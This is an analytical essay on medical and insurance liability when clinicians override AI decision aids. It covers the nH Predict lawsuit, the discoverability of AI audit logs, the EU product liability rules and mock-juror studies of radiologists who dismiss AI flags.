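Some of the most detailed rulings on discovery about an algorithm come from an insurance dispute over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), written from the perspective of a critic of insurers, describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

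His estate and other plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that the tool helps people plan care and that physicians decide whether to refuse coverage. About 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it, and about 122 medical directors review the cases that might end in refusal.

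The complaint's best-known figure, a 90 percent error rate, is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At these rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have tested the other 9,980.

A judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The company then asked to limit the first stage of discovery to the named patients. The court refused in September 2025 because splitting discovery would delay the case and duplicate litigation, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth accepted discovery on how naviHealth had used the tool but called many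 of the plaintiffs' other requests a "fishing expedition".

On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted much of what the plaintiffs wanted.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on its design, purpose and use, and its developers' names | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Oversight | Documents from the company's AI Review Board about the tool, and the members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
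| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for staff who recommend care after hospital | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Money | Projected savings on claims for care after hospital | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |

These limits fit the contract claim because whether the tool replaced doctors depends on how people used it, which the source code could not show. If the plaintiffs claimed that the software itself was defective, they would have a much stronger case for seeing the code and data.

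The order does not specifically mention an override log. Such a log would be good evidence for UnitedHealth that doctors were deciding if it showed that medical directors often extended coverage beyond the tool's prediction, but it would help the plaintiffs if it showed that coverage nearly always ended when the tool predicted. Potter reports that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The staff records that Elkins ordered could show how much pressure the target put on them.

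UnitedHealth received an extra month, until April 29, to produce documents going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. It also set March 11, 2027 as the end of fact discovery and December 6, 2027 as the trial-ready date. Those dates may have changed, because on September 1 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Scheduling Order* (2026), extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose other new dates. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth Group denies the main allegations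 and notes that the court has not certified a class.

### What the privileges protect

A hospital can withhold relevant material if a privilege covers it. State peer-review laws protect the work of committees in which doctors assess one another's care, so that they will speak frankly. These laws vary by state, and federal courts often don't apply them to claims under federal law. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects "patient safety work product". This consists mainly of reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organization, an outside body that studies such material to prevent harm. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer. The related work-product rule covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

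Usually, none of these covers a log that software creates during ordinary care. The 2005 act does not protect medical records or other original patient or provider records, and a hospital cannot make such a record privileged by sending a copy to a patient safety organization. Attorney-client privilege covers what the radiologist tells the hospital's lawyer, but not the underlying facts.

Hospitals have argued that audit trails would reveal legal strategy by showing which parts of a chart their risk managers or experts opened after an injury. Jacob cites *Hall v. Flannery* (2015), in which a federal court in Illinois held that neither peer-review privilege nor the work-product rule protected an audit trail.

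An analysis of the same log can be privileged, depending on who wrote it and why.

| Document about the head scan | Usual position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry with the flag and the "reject" click | Discoverable | Software created it during ordinary care |
| Peer-review committee's opinion of the dismissal | Protected under most state laws | Doctors wrote it to assess a colleague's care |
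| Analysis of dismissed flags for a patient safety organization | Protected if the hospital followed the act's procedures | The hospital prepared it to improve safety |
| Monthly count of dismissed flags for the vendor | Discoverable | The hospital prepared it for business reasons |
| Radiologist's confidential account to the hospital's lawyer | Protected | She gave it so that the hospital could get legal advice |

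Copying a routine report to a lawyer does not make it privileged. The comments that doctors in Boston typed about broken alerts would also be hard to protect, because the doctors wrote them while treating patients. A radiologist who types "Fourth false alarm today" as her reason for overriding an alert should therefore assume that a patient's lawyer may read it. If she made the same complaint through a confidential safety-reporting system, the report might be privileged, but the lawyer could still ask her under oath how many false alarms she had seen that day.

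### Adverse inferences in English law

English courts can also draw adverse inferences from missing evidence. Berz cites *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), in which a goldsmith did not return the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, the court treated the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's arguments more sceptically because the employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a missing call log did not justify the inference the patient wanted, because nobody had a duty to preserve the log.

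Berz suggests from these cases that an inference from a missing AI record may depend on whether failing to keep the record breached a duty, and whether that duty was meant to protect against the kind of gap that resulted. If an English hospital deleted the head-scan flag, the man would have a harder case than Keefe because the EU AI Act's logging duties don't apply in England. He could rely instead on doctors' professional duties to keep adequate records. Berz thinks an inference is possible without a specific logging law, but that such a law makes the case for it much stronger.

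An adverse inference might decide a close case, but it does not shift the burden of proof to the hospital. Berz also doubts that patients will often succeed with *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence. Even a validated AI system produces false alarms and misses some cases, so an error alone does not show that anyone was careless.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

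Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces product-liability rules from 1985, will give people injured by defective software more help when evidence is missing or inaccessible. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. The old rules continue to govern earlier products.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally, so someone who has only lost a loan or a benefit cannot claim under it.

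The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, if the person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

If the defendant does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume whatever is too hard to prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.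 The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would not help the man much. The software flagged his bleed correctly, so his complaint is against the radiologist, and the directive does not cover negligence claims against doctors. If the software had missed the bleed, he could have asked a court to order the vendor to disclose its log of the scan. But the vendor might already have lawfully deleted the log after the AI Act's six-month minimum. It could then argue that the presumption for failing to disclose evidence should not apply, because it had no log at its disposal.

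The directive's preamble gives a failure to keep legally required logs as an example of a breach that leads to a product being presumed defective. However, the AI Act will not require logging in new diagnostic imaging software until August 2, 2028. For almost 20 months before then, patients injured by such software will be able to rely on the new liability rules but not on that logging duty.

### Whether to keep less

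Much of this material is discoverable, so defence lawyers have reason to want hospitals to keep less of it. Flynn, a hospital lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, warns that keeping "excess AI artifacts" makes the account in the clinical note less clear. A log might contain several draft recommendations and probabilities that no clinician saw, and a patient's lawyer could pick out the one that proved right. Hospitals also have to pay to store and search this material, and keeping it puts more patient data at risk.

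The separate repository that his colleague Shah recommends would keep these details out of the chart, but they would usually still be discoverable. Such logs are valuable to patients' lawyers because they can contain information that the chart lacks. Jacob's examples include how long a radiologist looked at an image and whether someone changed a record after the patient was injured. This information can also help the defence. If the audit trail shows that the radiologist spent seven minutes on the head scan, it is harder to claim that she barely looked at it. Tewfik and colleagues, writing for anaesthetists, observe that poor record keeping tends to go with a poor defence.

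Deleting the log can also destroy the hospital's best evidence about the AI system. Suppose the hospital performs 10,000 head scans a year, and the system flags 780, of which 190 show a real bleed. The radiologists dismiss all 590 false alarms but also 10 real bleeds. If one of those 10 patients sues, he has his scan and later diagnosis even if the log is gone. With the log, the hospital could show that the radiologists were right in 590 of their 600 dismissals and argue that dismissing a flag is not careless in itself.

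Deletion helps the hospital most if the patient never learns of the flag, but his lawyer can ask the radiologist under oath whether the system flagged anything. Flynn's argument is strongest for drafts and calculations that no clinician saw. If the radiologist did see the flag, the hospital is probably better off keeping the record of it and her response than explaining to a judge why that record is missing, although this also depends on how jurors react to a recorded disagreement.

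## How mock jurors judge a recorded disagreement with AI

Experiments in which members of the public act as jurors suggest that a flag that survives until trial can seriously hurt a radiologist's defense. Participants usually read a vignette, a short account of an invented case, and then judge the doctor. One case, from a study that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, is very close to the head scan. A radiologist misses a bleed in a stroke patient's brain and is sued for malpractice. In a second case, a radiologist misses a cancer in a patient's chest, and the patient dies after a delay in treatment.

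The 1,334 participants were US adults aged 18 to 89 whose primary language was English, according to the medical research digest 2 Minute Medicine. The bleed case was read by 652 participants and the cancer case by 682. Each person read one of five versions and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The article *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the share who found against the radiologist in each version.

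| What participants learned | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with using no AI, contradicting a correct flag raised the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. The AI's agreement helped her little. The six-point improvement in the bleed case could easily be chance, and there was almost no improvement in the cancer case. Bernstein calls the effect of contradicting a correct flag an "AI penalty", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

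In the bleed case, telling participants that half of the system's flags were false reduced the share who sided against the radiologist from 72.9 to 48.8 percent, which was not significantly different from the share with no AI. In the cancer case, the share fell only from 78.7 to 73.1 percent. With roughly 136 people reading each version, a drop that small could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen one condition and its outcome as more severe than the other, but the experiment did not test this. Most of the evidence that disclosing error rates protects radiologists therefore comes from one hypothetical case.

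It is also unclear what participants did with the numbers. Bernstein thinks that people tend to regard AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist once they hear that it makes mistakes. This would explain why even a flattering figure helped. When participants learned that only 1 percent of the AI's negative results were wrong, the share against a radiologist who had missed the same bleed fell from 50 to 34 percent. But they may instead have reasoned that a bleed must be very hard to see if such a good system missed it. (The figure is less impressive than it sounds. If 2 percent of scans show a bleed, software that never flagged anything would be wrong in only 2 percent of its negative results.)

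In the man's case, if jurors use the actual rate, the hospital should gain more from showing that three in four of its flags are false than from showing that one in two are. If any mention of errors makes jurors more forgiving, the exact rate hardly matters. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving different groups different rates for the same system, but this one did not.

These results bear on whether a hospital gains by deleting its logs. If the hospital kept the flag and could prove the error rate, the radiologist in the bleed case would be about as well off as if she had never used AI. No participant read a version of the case in which the hospital had deleted the evidence.

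### A reading before the flag

Bernstein and colleagues returned to the brain bleed case in *Nature Health* in March 2026 to test whether the radiologist's way of working would change the verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a 50-year-old who arrives at the emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleeding and causes permanent brain damage.

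Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. The other 140 read that she had first looked at it without AI and found nothing, then looked again after seeing the flag and reached the same conclusion. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 people in the first group (74.7 percent) found that she had breached her duty, compared with 74 (52.9 percent) in the second. The lower figure is close to the 56.3 percent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, but the follow-up had no such group for a direct comparison.

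The radiologist who looked twice took more care, and she also formed an opinion that the AI could not have influenced. The preprint's conclusion allows for either explanation, since it says that the penalty can be reduced by reading twice "or at least" by giving an interpretation before using AI. Testing a third version, in which she looked twice but only after seeing the flag, would help separate the two explanations. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The second suggestion is hard to accept, because the radiologist who read the scan only once still contradicted the AI.

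Participants knew about the earlier reading because the vignette described it, but a real radiologist would have to prove it. The audit trail for the man's scan is consistent with her having read it before the flag appeared or only afterward. She could testify that she had already looked at the scan and seen nothing, but the man's lawyer would point out that she has a motive to say so. A saved entry of "no acute bleed" at 13:58, four minutes before the flag appeared, would be much better evidence. Some systems also make it difficult to read a scan before seeing the AI's result. For instance, the clot detector that moves flagged scans to the top of the queue also displays its orange alert there.

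Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and he leaves each practice to weigh the extra time against the legal risk. If a practice chooses two readings but its software stores only the final report, it spends the extra time and may get none of the legal benefit.

### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

An earlier experiment looked at treatment decisions, in which a doctor can depart from the AI's advice, from normal practice, or from both. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose. Depending on the version, the system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the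 advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants and added 248 doctors from four German university hospitals. The doctors stood in for the independent medical experts whom German courts appoint, and whose opinions often decide malpractice cases.

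| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected, gave standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejected, gave unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Mock jurors judged a doctor less reasonable when the record showed that the AI had recommended a different dose, even if the doctor had followed normal practice. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the unusual dose, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was also 1.22 points for doctors who gave the unusual dose.

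By 2023, both differences had shrunk to 0.42 points. The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the penalty for disagreeing was only about a third of what it had been. People may have become less impressed by AI, though part of the fall may come from the later survey wording its question differently. Among 1,358 German laypeople, ratings of the unusual dose were almost the same with the AI's support (4.80) as without it (4.73).

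The German doctors were more lenient than either lay group, but they too gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. Most of these German doctors probably had little experience of testifying in court. No comparable experiment on AI advice appears to have recruited judges. Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, notes that most judges agree with most civil jury verdicts. This makes it less likely that judges would react very differently from mock jurors, but the finding is not specifically about AI.

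An older study of a much simpler tool did not find the same penalty. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow sent a filmed malpractice trial to jury-eligible adults across the United States (*The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, 2008). Their earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), gives the number of recipients as 1,000. The doctor in the film had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis. In some versions he used the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results.

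Mock jurors favoured the doctor if his decision fitted the symptoms, and his use of the AI's score made no difference to the verdict. But when they found doctors liable, they felt more punitive towards those who had gone against the score than towards those who had followed it. A recorded disagreement might therefore raise the damages in a case the doctor would have lost anyway, although the abstract reports how punitive jurors felt and not what they would have awarded.

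This result may be compatible with Bernstein's. The Alvarado score summarises symptoms that the jurors had already heard about, so it gave them little new information. In the brain-bleed vignette, the flag was almost the only evidence that anyone could have seen the bleed in time. A real trial would offer other evidence of that, so the flag might matter less.

### From a vignette to a trial

That other evidence would include the scan itself, which could make matters worse for the radiologist. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once it has been pointed out and jurors can see it for themselves. A saved AI image with the bleed outlined would make it easy for jurors to see. Participants who only read that the AI had flagged the scan did not see the bleed.

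In a real case, each side's expert would tell jurors how a competent radiologist responds to a flag, and this testimony could move the verdict in either direction. The experts could also dispute the error rate, which Bernstein's participants received as a fact. The hospital's expert might say that three in four of the system's flags are false. The man's expert could reply, just as truthfully, that the system catches 19 of every 20 bleeds. Nobody seems to have tested how jurors respond to hearing both figures, and a judge might allow neither if the hospital had no local records to support them.

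Deliberation could make the effect of a second reading much larger for juries than for individual jurors. Among twelve-person juries drawn at random from people like those in the follow-up study, about 94 percent would begin with a majority for the patient if the radiologist read the scan once, compared with about 47 percent if she read it twice. If the initial majority usually wins, the gap between the two ways of working would be 47 percentage points instead of 22.

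But discussion can change jurors' minds, especially when someone has explained the weaknesses in the evidence. In the mock-juror experiment *Individual versus group decision making*, cross-examination that exposed the flaws in a weak scientific study helped jurors tell it from a better one, partly by making their deliberations more productive. Cross-examining the software's vendor about false alarms might help jurors in a similar way.

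The experiments were also narrower than a trial. Bernstein's participants decided only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. At trial, the man would also have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented his injury. Participants also could not blame the software, the vendor or the hospital. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, show why this restriction might matter. They asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harm involving generative AI, and 36 percent gave some of it to the AI system. They then told participants that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the AI's share moved to the person who had used the system or to the victim in 27 to 73 percent of the relevant responses, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

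Some people who found against a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed may likewise have been blaming her for the software's mistake. This is uncertain because the scenarios in Nguyen and colleagues' study, which included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, did not involve a professional overriding a warning.

Every medical case involved harm, so the percentages don't measure a radiologist's risk of liability each time she dismisses a flag. Radiologists at the invented hospital dismiss 600 flags a year, and about 10 of those dismissals are wrong. If all 10 patients sued and 73 percent of them won, the radiologists would lose about 7 cases, or 1.2 percent of dismissals. Tobia and colleagues also distinguish the chance of harm from the chance of liability once harm has occurred. Most malpractice suits settle before a jury hears them, but lawyers who expect jurors to punish a doctor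 for disagreeing with AI will settle for more.

### Whether a written reason would help

None of the AI experiments varied whether the doctor had written down a reason for disagreeing. Advice to doctors tends to assume that writing one down helps. *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* (2018), written for emergency physicians, warns that a patient's lawyer can present an unexplained override as negligence. It recommends putting the explanation in an ordinary note if the software has no field for one.

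The nearest test of this advice is a 2008 study by Barry and colleagues that did not involve AI. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* (Durand, Moulton and colleagues, 2015) describes the study, in which mock jurors considered the case of a patient who declined a prostate cancer test and later turned out to have cancer. Among jurors told that the doctor's notes mentioned no discussion of the test's pros and cons, 83 percent found that the doctor had fallen below the standard of care, compared with 28 percent of those told that the notes recorded such a discussion. One participant explained that if something was not documented, it was not done.

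The effect is large, but the study had only 47 participants, and Durand and colleagues gave it a low quality score. The note also recorded the patient's informed choice, which shifts some of the responsibility to him in a way that a radiologist's reason for dismissing a flag would not.

Barry and colleagues based their case on a real one that had the opposite outcome. The doctor, Daniel Merenstein, had recorded the discussion in his notes and followed national guidelines. The patient denied that the discussion had taken place, and two physicians testified that doctors in Virginia simply performed the test. The jury cleared Merenstein but found his residency programme liable. Expert evidence about normal practice, which the mock jurors did not hear, may have influenced the jury more than the note did.

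A written reason could also work against a radiologist. "Calcification, unchanged since 2023" may make her mistake look like an error of judgement, but it also shows that she saw the spot, so she can't claim that the bleed was too faint to notice. "Fourth false alarm today" might win sympathy from jurors who learn how often the system is wrong, or convince them that she never looked properly. Researchers could test both reasons by adding them to the existing vignette, along with a version in which she gives no reason and one in which she never opened the flag. The last version would show whether jurors judge failing to open a flag more harshly than overriding it after consideration.

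## Whether recording disagreement discourages it

Radiologists who fear a jury may disagree with AI less often. Suppose the radiologist thinks the bright spot on the man's head scan is an old calcification. She remembers that the hospital will keep the AI's flag, so she reports a possible bleed and orders another scan that she doesn't think he needs. This is a chilling effect, a fall in justified disagreement with AI because the disagreement will be on record.

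People also wrongly follow machines when they have nothing to fear from disagreeing. Skitka measured this tendency, called automation bias, with a simple flight simulator in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Students worked with an automated aid, knowing that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Six times, the aid recommended an action that their other instruments contradicted, and on average students followed 3.92 of these recommendations. Fear of being recorded is unlikely to explain this, because anyone who checked their work would have trusted the gauges. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

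Fewer overrides can also mean better decisions. In the experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right three times in four, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If a log makes people like these reconsider before overriding, they should make fewer errors.

A count of overrides can't separate these effects. Suppose radiologists see 100 flags, of which 25 show real bleeds and 75 are false alarms. Before the hospital keeps records, they reject 60 of the false alarms and 5 of the bleeds. The hospital then starts recording every flag, and rejections fall from 65 to 61. If the radiologists now accept four more false alarms, recording has had a chilling effect. If they instead accept four bleeds they would have rejected, it has improved their work. Recording can't explain the 15 false alarms they accepted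 before it began, which must have been accepted for another reason, such as automation bias or hard-to-read images.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that records have a chilling effect has four steps:

1. A log makes disagreement with the AI visible to people who can punish it.
2. Those people punish a wrong disagreement more than a wrong agreement.
3. The person who decides expects this.
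4. In doubtful cases, that person therefore agrees with the AI when they should not.

The visibility of these records varies by hospital. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings in their image archives, but elsewhere the output may sit in a vendor's log or disappear. A record can influence only clinicians who know about it, and many probably don't know what their hospital keeps.

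The best evidence on punishment comes from the mock jurors, who judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged than for missing the same bleed when the AI missed it too. Those vignettes all concerned missed diagnoses. A radiologist who wrongly agrees with a false flag usually causes an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely than a missed diagnosis to lead to a lawsuit, so the real difference in legal risk between disagreeing and agreeing with the AI may be larger than in the vignettes.

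Clinicians' expectations are less clear. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on the jury studies, says radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He adds that patients then face anxiety and extra tests. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52 percent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, though the fear was not specifically about AI.

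In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025), ten physicians discussed an imaginary system that recommended drug doses. One worried that a lawyer might ask why they had rejected a recommendation, and said, "I'm a little concerned about how this data would be used." Another had no good plan for documenting decisions about AI advice because of the legal implications.

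But all ten also worried about doctors relying on AI without thinking, which could itself be negligent. Most said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. The argument predicts the opposite. Doctors may behave differently with a real system, especially one that is usually right. In *From resistance to reliance*, which interviewed 18 radiologists, half said they would take full responsibility for AI-related errors, so they would have no particular reason to agree with the AI to avoid blame.

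Neither group was describing a workplace that monitored its overrides. The Polish job-centre clerks, who hardly ever changed a profile, had more direct experience. Their worry about how superiors would react suggests they were deterred from overriding, but automation bias or haste could also explain their low override rate.

### Why only doubtful cases should change

If the first three steps hold, a simple model shows how the fourth could follow. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, consider someone who chooses between a safe and a risky action. For the radiologist, the safe action is to order another scan and the risky one is to report no bleed. Let *c*₁ be the cost of an unnecessary scan, *c*₂ the cost of a missed bleed, and *p* the probability of a bleed, given everything she knows, including the flag. She does best to report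 no bleed if

*p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If an unnecessary scan costs 1 and a missed bleed costs 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. Now suppose that missing a bleed that the AI flagged brings her an additional personal loss, *d*, from an audit, a lawsuit or a colleague's criticism. Her threshold becomes

*p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*).

If *d* is 20, the threshold falls to 1/40, or 2.5 percent. A radiologist who puts the chance of a bleed at 4 percent would dismiss the flag if nobody could find out about it, but would order a scan if the hospital kept a record of it. She would dismiss the flag at 1 percent and order the scan at 10 percent, whether or not the hospital kept a record.

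McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that people in this position follow recommendations too often, and that their decisions then make less use of information the machine lacks. This conclusion depends on the radiologist having weighed the two mistakes correctly to begin with. If she had treated a missed bleed as only 9 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, her threshold would have been 10 percent, and a modest extra penalty would have moved her closer to the right one.

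### An experiment with kept and deleted results

One published experiment, reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), has tested the effect of a record directly. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. For each one, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

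The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three they believed they were testing different AI programs, but Atalay had chosen the label for every film, "Normal" or "Abnormal", and used the same labels each time. The labels were right for 78 films and wrong for 12 (8 healthy films labelled abnormal and 4 cancers labelled normal). In one session the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI results would be kept, and in another that they would not. Three of the five radiologists in the final analysis had the "kept" session before the other, and two had it after. In the last session the results were again to be kept, and a box also marked any region the AI supposedly found suspicious.

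The researchers excluded the sixth radiologist, who suspected the real purpose of the study and had not noticed whether the results would be kept or deleted. The table gives error rates for the 12 films with wrong labels.

| Session | Unneeded follow-up, 8 healthy films labelled abnormal | Missed cancer, 4 cancers labelled normal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
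| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

When the AI was wrongly positive, radiologists made more errors if they thought the results would be kept (86.0 percent) rather than deleted (80.5 percent), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). When the AI was wrongly negative, the error rates were 33.0 and 26.7 percent respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

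These gaps represent very few decisions. Five radiologists reading eight films make 40 readings per session, so 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. For the missed cancers, 6.3 points out of 20 readings is about one. These counts are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The p-value comes from the same model and seems to depend heavily on it. If only two readings had changed, both in the same direction, a simple test would give a p-value of 0.5, because two coin tosses land the same way half the time.

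The experiment also allows a rough comparison between the chilling effect and the influence of the AI itself. A wrong "Abnormal" label that the radiologists expected to be deleted raised unneeded follow-ups from 51.4 to 80.5 percent, or about 12 extra readings. Keeping the label added about two more. Even if the chilling effect was real, most of the harm from the wrong labels occurred without it. The increase of 12 readings is also uncertain, because the session without AI always came first.

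McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests a weaker effect when the AI wrongly labels a film "Normal". A radiologist who contradicts that label risks only an unnecessary CT scan, for which few people would punish her. In the experiment, the gap was slightly larger for those films, but one reading out of 20 is far too little evidence to count against the model.

Bernstein and colleagues think the effect is probably larger in practice, since nobody in the experiment could be sued. But it could also be smaller, because the experiment repeatedly drew attention to what would happen to the results. The experimenter mentioned it in the instructions and on a sample evaluation sheet, and reinforced it while reading out the AI's results. A radiologist on a busy shift might not keep the hospital's retention policy in mind, and even in the experiment, one of the six didn't notice what would happen to the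 results.

Hospitals also need to know how keeping the AI's results affects the cases it gets right. If radiologists become a little more willing to follow a system that labels 78 of 90 films correctly, they could gain more from its correct labels than they lose from its wrong ones.

No replication seems to have appeared since 2023. Bernstein told AJMC in March 2026 that studies in which several radiologists read the same cases take a lot of time and money, and that related projects were under way. More readers would help, as would more films with wrong labels, because with only eight films, one or two unusual images could change the result.

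### Records that make agreement look bad

Two larger experiments found that being observed made people use AI less. In Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), 450 freelance workers on Upwork sorted images into categories. They gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. An HR specialist's ratings would help decide which 30 percent of them got a second job at double the pay. The specialist would see only accuracy for some workers, but for others would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

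Workers in the first group switched in 30.5 percent of cases, and those whose switching was visible switched in 26.2 percent. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They knew the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong records on the platform made no difference.

Their fear was reasonable. Almog later rehired some of the workers and had them rate one another, basing each rater's pay only on the future accuracy of the person they were matched with. On average, raters penalised a worker slightly more for following three additional AI recommendations than for one wrong answer.

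The effect also occurred without a financial incentive to use the AI less. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 220 people received a bonus only for a correct answer. All participants had to join a short video call afterwards to hear their result. Those who knew that the call would also compare their AI use with the average used the AI 4.5 percentage points less and were 2.7 points less accurate.

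These results contradict the simple claim that records make people agree with AI. They may still be compatible with Bernstein's results, because the records differed. An HR specialist saw a worker's overall rate of agreement, and a high rate could suggest that the worker had little judgement of their own. A jury sees a single disagreement, after learning that it did harm. Radiologists at one hospital could face both pressures at once. They might disagree more often if their department published monthly agreement rates, and less often on scans where they feared a lawsuit.

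Managers can also influence whether using a tool or overriding it looks bad. In *Better Together?*, the child-protection experiment in which access to a score reduced racial gaps, managers had encouraged workers to consult the tool in team meetings and trained them to recognize information they had that the tool lacked. Almog suggests that this may have made using the tool less embarrassing. At UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, by contrast, staff reportedly risked discipline if patients' stays departed from the algorithm's prediction, so they had a reason to agree with it whether or not disagreements were recorded.

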